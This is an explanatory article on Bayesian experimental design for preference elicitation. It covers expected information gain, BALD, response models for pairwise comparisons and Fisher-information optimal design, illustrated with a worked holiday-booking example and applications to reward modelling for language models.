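# Bayesian experimental design and expected information gain for preference queries

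## Choosing a question as an experiment

Bayesian experimental design is a branch of statistics for choosing which data to collect. The experimenter writes down current beliefs as probabilities, predicts what each candidate experiment would likely show, and runs the one with the best expected result. Psychology, physics, bioinformatics and neuroscience are among the fields that have used it (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, 2023).

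We can use the same method to find out what somebody wants. A shopping site with a thousand cameras to recommend faces this problem, as does a company that wants its language model to reply in ways people like. The person's preferences take the place of the unknown physical constant in a laboratory experiment, a question is the experiment, and the reply is the measurement. Statisticians call the chosen experiment a design, but in work on preferences it is usually called a query. People answer only so many queries before they lose patience, so it matters which ones the system asks.

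### Why comparisons, and why so few

Most people cannot put a reliable number on how much they want something. In *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) give this as their reason for asking people to compare options ("which of these do you prefer?") and allowing for error in the replies.

Comparisons can be more accurate than ratings, even though a rating should in theory teach more, because a score between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values, a choice between two options can take only two, and sorting the scores recovers the comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that argument with seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. They gave each task to 100 people, randomly assigning each person either to give numbers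 or to choose which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. For distances between cities, the converted numbers were wrong 46% of the time and the direct comparisons 17%. For ages guessed from photographs, the figures were 17% and 13%. Direct comparisons had a lower error rate and took less time in all seven tasks, which suggests that people do not compare two things by first scoring each.

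Unlike preferences, though, most of those tasks had a right answer. The two closest to matters of taste were judging advertising taglines and judging the relevance of image search results. For these, Shah and colleagues could only measure how often participants disagreed with one another. Participants disagreed slightly less when comparing items than when rating them (29% against 31% for taglines, 22% against 27% for relevance). The case for comparing preferences therefore rests more on speed (a median of 251 seconds against 342 for the taglines) and on calibration. Some raters score more generously than others, and a rater's standards can drift over time. Comparisons avoid both problems. A later analysis, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), gives conditions under which each method works better. These depend on how noisy each kind of answer is and how widely the items vary in quality,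 but not on the number of items or answers.

Comparisons are now also the usual data for training language models. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the standard approach, in which developers collect pairwise choices, fit a reward model (a network that scores each reply) to them, and then train the language model to write replies that score well.

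Every answer takes time, effort or money. Viappiani and Boutilier write that fully assessing a person's preferences is usually impractical because each question takes time and mental effort. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) gave each participant five minutes of questions from OPEN, a system that learns what news a person likes to read. Companies that buy labels can afford many more questions, but they pay for each answer. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives 80% as the possible saving in labelling costs from well-chosen comparisons, but it doesn't tie that figure to a particular experiment.

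### The holiday example

A small case makes the rest easier to follow. An assistant has to book a trip for somebody, either to the beach or to the mountains. The trip is worth 10 to the person if it is the one they prefer and 0 otherwise. The assistant starts with no idea which one that is, so the odds are even. Three questions are available before it books:

- **The seat question.** Aisle or window? The odds are even here too, and the person always answers truthfully. The answer has no bearing on the booking.
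- **The destination question.** Beach or mountain? The person has not thought about it much and names the trip they would really prefer 80% of the time.
- **The twin-hotel question.** Which of these two hotels? The person values them equally and answers at random.

The assistant is uncertain about the destination and the seat. Knowing one gives no clue to the other, so there are four possible users, each with probability one quarter.

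### From an answer to a posterior

The standard notation is short. The reward parameters θ (theta) are the unknown quantities that fix how much the person values each option. In the holiday example θ is the pair of preferences, for destination and seat. The prior, p(θ), is the system's belief about θ before the question. The query is q and the answer is y, which counts as a random variable until the person replies. The response model, p(y | θ, q), gives the probability of each answer from a person with preferences θ. After the reply, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

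p(θ | y, q) = p(θ) · p(y | θ, q) / p(y | q)

The denominator is the overall probability of hearing that answer, which comes from adding up the numerator over every possible θ.

Suppose the assistant asks the destination question and the person says "beach". Half of all possible people are beach-lovers, and a beach-lover gives this answer with probability 0.8, so the probability that the person is a beach-lover and says "beach" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A mountain-lover says "beach" by mistake with probability 0.2, so the corresponding probability for mountain-lovers is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The total probability of the answer "beach" is therefore 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the posterior probability that the person prefers the beach is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

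That posterior becomes the prior for the next question. If the assistant asks about the destination another way, again with 80% accuracy, and hears "beach" a second time, the weights for beach and mountain are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the belief in the beach rises to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%. If it hears "mountain" instead, both weights are 0.16 and the belief returns to 50%. Both calculations assume that errors in the two answers are independent given θ. This is the usual assumption in the field, and Vendrov, Lu and colleagues state it explicitly in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2020). It is optimistic for repeated questions, since a person who got the first answer wrong for a reason will probably get the second wrong for the same reason.

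Realistic versions differ mainly in size. In OPEN, θ is a list of ten weights, one for each feature of a news article, such as whether it discusses science. An article's value to the reader is the weighted sum of its features. Handa and colleagues have a language model propose the ten features and rank them by importance, and they give the higher-ranked weights a wider prior. Vendrov and colleagues note that a recommender usually gets its prior from earlier users. Because the weights are continuous, OPEN can't list every possible θ. It keeps a sample of plausible ones, reweights each sampled θ by the probability of the reader's answer under that θ, and draws a fresh sample from a bell curve fitted to the result.

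### Two models of a noisy answer

Every one of these calculations leans on the response model, so it needs a definition. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model, also called the logistic model. Each option has a reward r, a single number for how much the person values it, and the chance that the person picks a over b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(a) − r(b))))

The parameter β measures how reliable the person's choices are. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that answers are purely random at β = 0 and become perfect as β goes to infinity. Some papers, including one by Vendrov and colleagues, instead use a temperature, which is 1/β. Only the difference in reward enters the formula, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing, and comparisons can never determine the absolute level of a person's rewards. Doubling every reward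 while halving β also changes nothing.

The main alternative is constant noise, where the person picks the worse option with the same fixed probability for every pair of options. The table gives the chance of picking the better option under each model.

| Gap in reward | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 3 | Constant noise, 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | no better option exists |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 80% |
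| 1 | 73% | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | over 99.99% | 80% |

The logistic model fits both holiday questions. The twin hotels have a gap of 0, so the person answers at random whatever β is. The destinations have a gap of 10, so an accuracy of 80% requires β = ln(4)/10, or about 0.14. A constant-noise model sets the 80% directly, but it needs a special rule for ties like the twin hotels, because neither answer is wrong.

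The same answer also shifts beliefs by different amounts under the two models. With constant noise at 20%, any answer shifts the odds between "a is better" and "b is better" by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the logistic model, an answer shifts the odds between "a is better by some gap" and "b is better by the same gap" by a factor of exp(β × gap). At β = 1, that factor is 2.7 for a gap of 1 and about 55 for a gap of 4. An accidental wrong answer therefore does limited harm under constant noise, but under the logistic model it can nearly rule out the truth, which matters when the assumed model of the person is wrong.

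The logistic model is psychologically plausible, since people confuse similar things more often than different ones. It is also easy to fit, using ordinary logistic regression on reward differences. But its assumptions are strong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: a single number captures the person's preferences, only differences in that number matter, preferences are transitive (whoever prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c), and answers to different pairs are independent and unaffected by who is answering. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident reply that is wrong.

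Preference labels can be very noisy even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from that model differed from those a noiseless judge would have given. This figure depends on the simulation's pairs and reward scale, so it does not estimate how often real people make such errors.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

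To compare questions by what they teach, one needs a measure of how uncertain a belief is. The standard one is Shannon's entropy. For a set of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has two outcomes with probability ½ each, and log₂ ½ = −1, so H = −(½ × (−1) + ½ × (−1)) = 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. One that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, and this is also the assistant's uncertainty about the destination after it hears "beach" once. The four equally likely people at the start of the holiday example amount to 2 bits, one for the destination and one for the seat.

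A two-way choice has at most 1 bit of entropy, so a comparison can convey less information than a score can. An answer can also increase entropy. When the assistant hears "beach" and then "mountain", its uncertainty about the destination falls from 1 bit to 0.72 and then returns to 1. The second answer was useful because it corrected an overconfident belief, but nobody could have known that answer beforehand.

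### The general recipe

A question therefore needs a score that does not depend on knowing the answer, and Bayesian design gets one by averaging. Take a candidate query and list its possible answers. For each answer, compute the posterior it would produce and put a number, the utility, on ending up there. Weight each of these numbers by the current probability of the answer and add them up. Do the same for every candidate and ask the one with the highest total. Chaloner and Verdinelli, in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, write this as one formula, which for a finite set of answers is

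U(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) · max_d Σ_θ p(θ | y, q) · U(d, θ, q, y)

Here d is the decision that follows the answer, such as which trip to book. The inner sum is the expected utility of a decision under the posterior, the maximum picks the best decision for that answer, and the outer sum averages over the possible answers. When the purpose is only to learn, no decision follows, and the utility measures how informative the posterior is.

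Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the method for business decisions in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and called it "preposterior analysis" because it examines posteriors before the data exist. Lindley had already proposed Shannon's measure of information for experiments meant to yield knowledge rather than decisions, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), and in 1972 he set out a general theory covering both.

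Bayesians normally reason only from the data they have, but Chaloner and Verdinelli call design the one situation where averaging over possible data makes sense, because the data are unknown when the choice is made. The average can also include the time a question takes or the annoyance it causes. Raiffa and Schlaifer split the utility into a part for the final decision and a part for the experiment, and a question is then worth asking only if its expected benefit outweighs that burden. With several questions, the system asks one, updates its posterior, and repeats the calculation until it stops and acts. The holiday example can be worked out by hand. For larger problems, the computation these averages require was, according to Rainforth and colleagues, arguably the main reason so few people used the method.

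The recipe leaves the choice of utility open, and Chaloner and Verdinelli warn that the best design for estimating a quantity need not be the best for predicting one. The same problem arises in the holiday example. The assistant considers the two possible answers to each of its three questions equally likely. The answer to the seat question is certain to tell it something it does not know, but it will book the same trip either way.

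## Expected information gain

When a system asks a question only to learn, the natural utility for the general recipe is the amount of uncertainty that the answer removes. Before the question, the system's uncertainty about the person is the entropy of its prior, H[p(θ)]. After an answer y, it is the entropy of the posterior, H[p(θ | y, q)]. The difference between the two is the information gain from that answer. Averaging the gain over the possible answers, as the recipe requires, gives the expected information gain (EIG) of the query:

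EIG(q) = H[p(θ)] − Σ_y p(y | q) · H[p(θ | y, q)]

The definition of EIG has not changed since Lindley proposed it. *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (Dinkel, Ana and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to choose tests for calibrating engineering simulations. Rainforth and colleagues describe EIG as the most common criterion in Bayesian design and typically the best-performing.

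In the holiday example, either answer to the destination question cuts the assistant's uncertainty about the destination from 1 bit to 0.722 and leaves its uncertainty about the seat unchanged, so the EIG is 0.278 bits.

Suppose the person said "beach" and the assistant asks about the destination again. The person says "beach" again with probability 0.68, which reduces the uncertainty from 0.722 to 0.323 bits, and says "mountain" with probability 0.32, which raises it to 1 bit. The EIG is therefore 0.68 × 0.399 − 0.32 × 0.278 = 0.182 bits, which is positive even though one of the answers would leave the assistant less certain than before.

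### Four ways to write the same number

The formula has three other standard forms. Getting from one to the next takes only Bayes' rule and some regrouping.

Start with the two entropies. The entropy of the prior is the average of −log₂ p(θ) over the prior. The expected entropy of the posterior is the average of −log₂ p(θ | y, q) over all pairs of a person θ and an answer y, weighted by how likely each pair is. We can average the prior's logarithm over the same pairs, because adding up the pairs over every answer gives back the prior. Subtracting one from the other gives

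EIG(q) = Σ_θ Σ_y p(θ, y | q) · log₂ [ p(θ | y, q) / p(θ) ]

Now group the terms by answer. For a fixed y, the sum over θ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior to the posterior, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. So

EIG(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) · KL( p(θ | y, q) ‖ p(θ) )

In this form, EIG is how far the answer is expected to move the system's beliefs. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) point out in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* that the KL divergence and the fall in entropy can differ a good deal for a single answer. When the assistant asks about the destination a second time, hearing "beach" again moves its beliefs by 0.117 bits and hearing "mountain" moves them by 0.322 bits, although "mountain" raises the entropy. Weighted by their probabilities, the two divergences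 average 0.182 bits, the same as the expected fall in entropy. Ebrahimi and colleagues add that this equality is special to Shannon's entropy and does not generally hold for alternatives such as Rényi's.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(θ | y, q) / p(θ) equals p(θ, y | q) / (p(θ) · p(y | q)), which is symmetric in θ and y. The average of its logarithm over the joint distribution of θ and y is the mutual information between the person's preferences and the answer. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) explain in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* that, because of this symmetry, seeing the answer reveals as much about the preferences, on average, as knowing the preferences would reveal about the answer.

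Because of that symmetry, we can compute EIG from the answer's entropy instead. Bayes' rule also makes the ratio equal to p(y | θ, q) / p(y | q), and grouping the terms by person gives

EIG(q) = H[p(y | q)] − Σ_θ p(θ) · H[p(y | θ, q)]

The predictive entropy, H[p(y | q)], measures the system's uncertainty about the person's answer. The EIG is this entropy minus a noise term, which is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain, on average, if the person's preferences were known exactly. For the destination question, the predictive entropy is 1 bit and the noise term is 0.722 bits, the entropy of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, so the EIG is again 0.278 bits.

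EIG also fits the recipe from the previous section, with a report of beliefs in place of a decision such as which trip to book. Suppose the assistant has to state a probability for each possible person and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave the true one. Under this rule, the assistant does best by reporting its honest beliefs. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, show that EIG is the expected improvement in this score from seeing the answer, an argument that goes back to Bernardo in 1979. In the destination example, the assistant starts by giving the true trip a probability of 0.5, which scores −1. After one answer, it gives the true trip a probability of 0.8 in 80% of cases and 0.2 in the rest, for an average score of −0.722, which is an improvement of 0.278.

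### Why comparisons use the answer's entropy

The parameter form of EIG, the one in the definition, takes a lot of computation. For every candidate query and every possible answer, the system has to compute a new posterior and its entropy. With 1,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, the system must compute 2,000 posteriors before it asks anything. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, explain that the entropy is usually intractable when θ has many dimensions, and that estimates from samples are notoriously prone to bias. In some flexible models, θ is a function instead of a list of numbers, and its entropy is not well defined.

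The answer form avoids both problems. It requires only the current posterior, which the system already has and can reuse for every candidate query. Its entropies are over a choice between two options, so each takes one line of arithmetic to compute.

Comparisons simplify the calculation further because only the gap in reward between the two options affects the answer. Both terms therefore depend only on the system's beliefs about that gap, however many parameters θ has. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), a study of personalised vibration feedback, uses this to score pairs of vibrations. Its predictive entropy has a closed form, and its noise term is an average over a one-dimensional Gaussian.

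Houlsby and colleagues named the answer form Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), the name most machine-learning researchers know it by. They describe the best query as one where the model's overall prediction is uncertain but each setting of θ gives a confident prediction, so the predictions disagree.

To see why both conditions matter, suppose the system's information so far fits four possible people equally well, and its next question might be "a or b?"

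| Chance that each possible person picks a | Predictive entropy | Noise term | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 90%, 50%, 50%, 10% | 1 bit | 0.735 bits | 0.265 bits |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.286 bits | 0.286 bits | 0 |

In the top row, the four people split into two confident camps, so the answer is fairly reliable evidence of which camp the real person belongs to. In the 50% row, each of the four is equally likely to give either answer, and in the 95% row, all four confidently favor the same answer. In both of these rows, the system learns nothing by asking.

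*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for getting language models to ask better questions, shows the same contrast in the game Twenty Questions. The model has to guess a famous person and already knows that the person is male and was born in the twentieth century. In the paper's illustrative figures, "Is this person European?" has a predictive entropy of 0.97 and a noise term of 0.17, so its EIG is 0.80. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has almost as high a predictive entropy, 0.89, but its noise term is 0.88 because the model would be nearly as unsure of the answer if it knew who the person was. Its EIG is 0.01.

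Other recent papers interpret the two terms in the same way. *Beyond Labels* (2026) gives the example of asking people to label neutral words such as "table", where most of the uncertainty comes from inconsistent labelling and little from what the system has yet to learn. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), in which a system asks an expert how pairs of variables are related, distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it could not. Predictive entropy includes both, and subtracting the noise term leaves only the epistemic part.

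### The holiday questions

In the holiday example, the assistant considers both answers to each of the three questions equally likely, so every question has a predictive entropy of 1 bit. The questions differ only in the noise term.

| Question | Predictive entropy | Noise term | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat (always truthful) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Destination (80% accurate) | 1 bit | 0.722 bits | 0.278 bits |
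| Twin hotels (random) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling, a popular shortcut, asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. With two possible answers, this is the question with the highest predictive entropy. All three holiday questions tie on this criterion, so a system using it would be as likely to ask about the twin hotels as about the destination.

The same thing happens with the logistic response model. Suppose that half of all people value option a above option b by some gap, the other half value b above a by the same gap, and β = 1. The predictive entropy is 1 bit whatever the gap is, but the EIG is 0 for a gap of 0, 0.04 bits for a gap of 0.5, 0.16 for a gap of 1, 0.47 for a gap of 2 and 0.87 for a gap of 4. Uncertainty sampling therefore scores a pair of near-identical chatbot replies as highly as a pair that splits people into two camps. A company that used it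 to choose which replies to send for labelling could spend much of its budget on nearly random labels that reveal little about people's preferences.

Houlsby and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by comparing BALD with maximum entropy sampling, which uses predictive entropy alone, and with several other methods. Maximum entropy sampling did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. It was equivalent to BALD on a dataset without noise. It also matched BALD on many of the real datasets, which the researchers took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Over all the classification datasets, it usually needed somewhat more labels than BALD to reach nearly the accuracy that the full pool of labels would give.

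Houlsby and colleagues also ran three preference tests, in which BALD did better than random questions. But they built the comparisons from numerical datasets, so the answers came from recorded values, not people's tastes. Human preferences are probably noisier, as the disagreements over advertising taglines suggest, so the noise term should matter more for them than it did in most of those tests.

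The noise term comes entirely from the assumed response model. If the assistant wrongly assumed that the person prefers one of the twin hotels and names the preferred one 80% of the time, it would give the hotel question an EIG of 0.278, the same as the destination question. Abdulsamad and colleagues note that EIG uses the response model twice, to compute the posterior and to predict answers, which makes it particularly fragile when that model is wrong.

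### When predictive entropy is enough

Uncertainty sampling and EIG rank queries in the same order whenever the noise term is the same for every query, because subtracting a constant from every score does not change the order.

If the person never makes mistakes, the noise term is always zero, and EIG equals predictive entropy. The noise term is also the same for every query under the constant-noise model from the previous section, provided there are no ties. For example, if the person picks the worse option 20% of the time for every pair, the noise term is always 0.722 bits, and the best query is the one whose predicted answer probabilities are closest to 50/50.

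Pallone and colleagues study a more general version, in which θ determines which option the person truly prefers and noise then distorts the answer in a way that depends only on that preference. Under this assumption, the answer gives exactly as much information about θ as it gives about the true preference. But uncertainty sampling can still fail to choose the most informative query, because the error rate can depend on which option the person prefers. For example, if people who prefer the left option always say so, while people who prefer the right option choose the left by mistake 20% of the time, the noise term is 0.722 bits multiplied by the probability that the person prefers the right option, so it varies from query to query.

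Under the logistic model, the noise depends on the reward gap, so the noise term usually varies between pairs. The two criteria can still agree if all the candidate pairs are about equally hard to judge, but a designer should check that before using the shortcut.

### At most one bit per comparison

The number of possible answers also limits EIG. A choice between two options has a predictive entropy of at most 1 bit, and the noise term cannot be negative, so no comparison can have an EIG above 1 bit. A comparison reaches this limit only if the system considers both answers equally likely and every possible person would answer with certainty, as in the seat question. A choice between k options can yield at most log₂ k bits, which is about 1.58 bits for three options.

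This sets a minimum number of questions that a system needs. If each of the shopping site's thousand cameras is equally likely to be the customer's favourite, the site starts with log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of uncertainty. Whatever comparisons it chooses, it needs at least ten truthful answers to be sure of finding the favourite. If the customer picks the wrong camera 20% of the time, each comparison yields at most 0.278 bits, and the minimum rises to 36. The site can ask fewer questions only if it starts with a more informative prior, asks questions whose answers can give more information, or accepts a good camera that may not be the favourite.

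A rating out of 100 has a much higher limit, about 6.6 bits, but only a perfectly consistent person could convey that much.

### Properties that make it attractive

EIG is additive across a series of questions. The total is the EIG of the first question plus the expected EIG of each later one, given the answers so far. Asking about the destination twice gives 0.278 + 0.182, or 0.46 bits. Treating the two replies as a single answer with four possible values gives the same total, which is the answer's entropy of 1.904 bits minus a noise term of 2 × 0.722. Repeating the question with independent errors brings the total closer to 1 bit but never above it, because the assistant started with only 1 bit of uncertainty about the destination. Rainforth and colleagues add the condition that the system must update its beliefs about everything in its model after each answer, including the parts it is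 not trying to learn.

EIG also doesn't depend on how we write θ, even though the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units. A reward weight that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 has an entropy of 0 bits, and doubling the scale raises this to 1 bit. The same bit is added to the prior and to every posterior, so it cancels out. Other changes, such as describing a person's reliability by the temperature 1/β instead of by β, can alter the fall in entropy after a particular answer. But EIG is a mutual information, and Ebrahimi and colleagues note that mutual information is unaffected by any one-to-one change in how we write θ or the answer. Such changes therefore don't affect how EIG ranks questions, though they can affect the rankings given by some of the classical alternatives.

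EIG is never negative, and it is zero only if the answer is independent of θ. This is because EIG is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative, so it can be zero only if every possible answer leaves the prior unchanged. The twin-hotel question has zero EIG, as does any question that every possible person would answer in the same way. Any question with even a slight connection to the person's preferences has positive EIG, so EIG alone gives a system no reason to stop asking.

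### Bits that nobody needs

The main objection to EIG is that it treats all uncertainty about θ as equally worth removing. In the holiday example, the seat question has a much higher EIG, although its answer doesn't affect the booking.

The usual reply is that θ need not include every unknown. Rainforth and colleagues point out that one can define an EIG for almost any quantity, including the best option or the model's future predictions. If the assistant counts only information about the destination, the seat question scores 0, because knowing the destination would not make its answer any easier to predict. The destination question still scores 0.278 bits and becomes the best choice.

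Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that if observations are independent given θ, the data never provide more information about a future observation than about θ. EIG for the whole of θ is therefore an upper bound on EIG for a person's next choice. But a query that raises this bound need not provide more information about the next choice, so the best query for learning θ may not be the best for predicting that choice.

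The prior also affects which bits a system pursues. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot starts with a tight prior over some features of the task and a nearly flat prior over others. Maximising EIG then directs its questions to the uncertain features without any change to the criterion. This works when the robot does know about the other features, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the holiday assistant doesn't know which seat the person prefers. Giving it a confident prior about the seat would misstate its beliefs.

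Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, provide some evidence of how large the problem is. They simulated people whose preferences an assistive robot had to learn from comparisons, and counted the queries it needed to predict new comparisons with 10% error. It needed 958 random queries, 563 chosen by EIG, and 413 chosen by a third method. The third method also uses mutual information, but it scores a query by how much it reduces uncertainty about a chosen set of comparisons, the close ones between options the robot could carry out.

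EIG's advantage over random queries shrank as the number of outcomes people might care about grew, and in the largest case EIG needed more queries than random selection. Park and Collins suggest that EIG favored parts of the space where the robot had little data and its candidate reward models disagreed only because they extrapolated differently. That fits the objection, but some of the shortfall may come from errors in the robot's predictions of what each action would do to the person, which it needed to score queries. When the robot was judged only on its final choice, with every option available, EIG did about as well as the targeted method, which had needed fewer queries. The targeted method did better when the robot had to reuse what it had learned under 210 different restrictions on its controls.

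## Fisher information and classical optimal design

In classical optimal design, the experimenter picks the data that will give the most precise estimate of θ and measures that precision without a prior. The calculations take little compute because they need only matrix arithmetic, with no averaging over possible posteriors. Several recent methods for choosing comparisons use these calculations.

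### How much an answer reveals about θ

Suppose, as in OPEN, that a person's reward for an option is a weighted sum of the option's features, with weights θ. For the question "a or b?", let x be the features of a minus the features of b, so that a's reward exceeds b's by u = θᵀx. Under the logistic model, with β = 1 to fix the scale, the person picks a with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of an answer responds to small changes in θ. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) uses the standard definition, which starts with the gradient of the log-probability of an answer. This gradient lists how fast the log-probability changes as each weight changes. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a matrix, and the Fisher information is the average of that matrix over the possible answers.

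For a comparison, the gradient is (1 − p)x if the person picks a and −px if the person picks b. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

p · (1 − p)² · xxᵀ + (1 − p) · p² · xxᵀ = p(1 − p) · xxᵀ

The matrix xxᵀ shows which features the question is about. Suppose a chatbot's replies have two features, length and formality, and the system shows the person two replies that differ only in length. Every entry of xxᵀ involving formality is then zero, so the answer gives no information about how much the person cares about formality.

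Information from independent answers adds up, so the total after a series of questions is the matrix M, the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the questions. With enough answers, the inverse M⁻¹ approximates the covariance matrix of the errors in the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors.

### The 92% question

With a single feature, we can find the best question by calculus. Let θ be how much a person values each extra 100 words in a reply, and let x be the difference in length between two replies, in hundreds of words. The Fisher information is x²p(1 − p). Setting u = θx turns this into u²p(1 − p)/θ², so for a given θ the best pair maximises u²p(1 − p).

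| Reward gap u | Chance of picking the favoured reply | u²p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives u(2p − 1) = 2, which holds at u ≈ 2.40. The most informative pair is therefore one where the person picks the favoured reply about 92% of the time. If θ is 0.8, the two replies should differ by 300 words. The answer is mostly noise if the difference is much smaller, and if it is much larger, the person would nearly always give the same answer for a wide range of values of θ.

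This conflicts with the common advice to ask the question whose answer is 50-50. The factor p(1 − p) does peak at 50%, but with one feature the only 50-50 pair is two replies of the same length. Like the twin-hotel question, comparing them gives no information about the preference for length.

With several features, a 50-50 pair can be useful because the options can differ a lot and still balance out. For example, a long, casual reply against a short, formal one might have u = 0 and a large x. Such questions show how the person trades one feature against another, but they carry no information about the overall size of θ, which under the logistic model is how reliably the person chooses. To learn the size of θ, the system has to ask some questions where one option is clearly better.

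The 50-50 rule is right under constant noise, but 50-50 then describes the system's beliefs about which option the person prefers. If the person errs 20% of the time on every pair, a small change in θ doesn't change the answer probabilities unless it reverses the person's preference. Fisher information is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't be used to choose queries.

For the logistic model, the 92% result agrees with EIG when the system already knows θ fairly well. EIG in nats is then approximately half the variance of the system's beliefs about θ times the Fisher information (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the system believes that θ is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the 300-word pair has an EIG of about 0.005 bits. A pair of equal length, which uncertainty sampling would choose, has an EIG of zero.

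### Turning the matrix into a score

With several features, M is a matrix, and two designs can each be better in different directions. The classical criteria, which are known by letters, each reduce M to one number. Chau, Segers and colleagues (2026) give formulas for most of them in *cvxoptdes*, a paper on software for optimal design.

To see how they differ, suppose the system can ask ten questions, each of one of two kinds. A length question compares two replies that differ by 2 units of length, so x = (2, 0), and a formality question compares two that differ by 1 unit of formality, so x = (0, 1). To leave out the factor p(1 − p), suppose for now that each answer is a direct reading of the reward gap with noise of variance 1, so that each question adds xxᵀ to M. Each length question then adds 4 to the information about length, and each formality question adds 1 to the information about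 formality.

| Criterion | Formula | What it keeps small | Best split (length, formality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | maximise det M | the volume of the region of plausible θ | 5, 5 |
| A | minimise the trace of M⁻¹ | the average variance of the estimated weights | 3, 7 |
| E | maximise the smallest eigenvalue of M | the variance in the worst-estimated direction | 2, 8 |
| G | minimise the largest xᵀM⁻¹x over all candidate x | the variance of the worst prediction about a candidate pair | 5, 5 |

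D-optimality limits overall uncertainty, but it can leave one weight poorly estimated if the others are precise enough to compensate. In the example, it gives a variance of 0.2 for formality and 0.05 for length. A-optimality allocates more questions to the weight that is harder to measure. E-optimality guards against leaving any combination of features barely tested, and here it makes the two variances equal at 0.125. G-optimality limits the largest variance of the predictions rather than the weights, so it suits a system that must be accurate on every pair it might meet. I-optimality uses the average prediction variance instead of the largest.

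The A and E results depend on the units. If we measured length in units twice as large, the length pair would have x = (1, 0) and both criteria would choose a 5, 5 split. Changing the units multiplies det M by the same constant for every design, so the D split does not change. The design that maximizes EIG does not change either, and EIG is closely related to the D criterion.

### When maximising EIG is D-optimal design

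Suppose the answer is a number, y = θᵀx plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the prior over θ is Gaussian with covariance matrix S. Here M is the sum of xxᵀ/σ² over the questions. Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian posterior with covariance (S⁻¹ + M)⁻¹. The entropy of a Gaussian in d dimensions with covariance C is ½ log₂((2πe)ᵈ det C). Subtracting the posterior's entropy from the prior's cancels the constants and leaves

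EIG = ½ log₂ [ det(S⁻¹ + M) / det(S⁻¹) ]

The denominator is the same for every set of questions, so maximising EIG means maximising det(S⁻¹ + M). This is D-optimal design with the prior counted as extra data, and S⁻¹ matters less as answers accumulate. In the ten-question example, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight, the 5, 5 split has an EIG of 3.49 bits, compared with 3.35 for the A-optimal split and 3.17 for the E-optimal one.

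This formula does not include the answers. In a linear Gaussian model, the posterior is equally narrow whatever the person says, so the system can choose all its questions before asking any of them.

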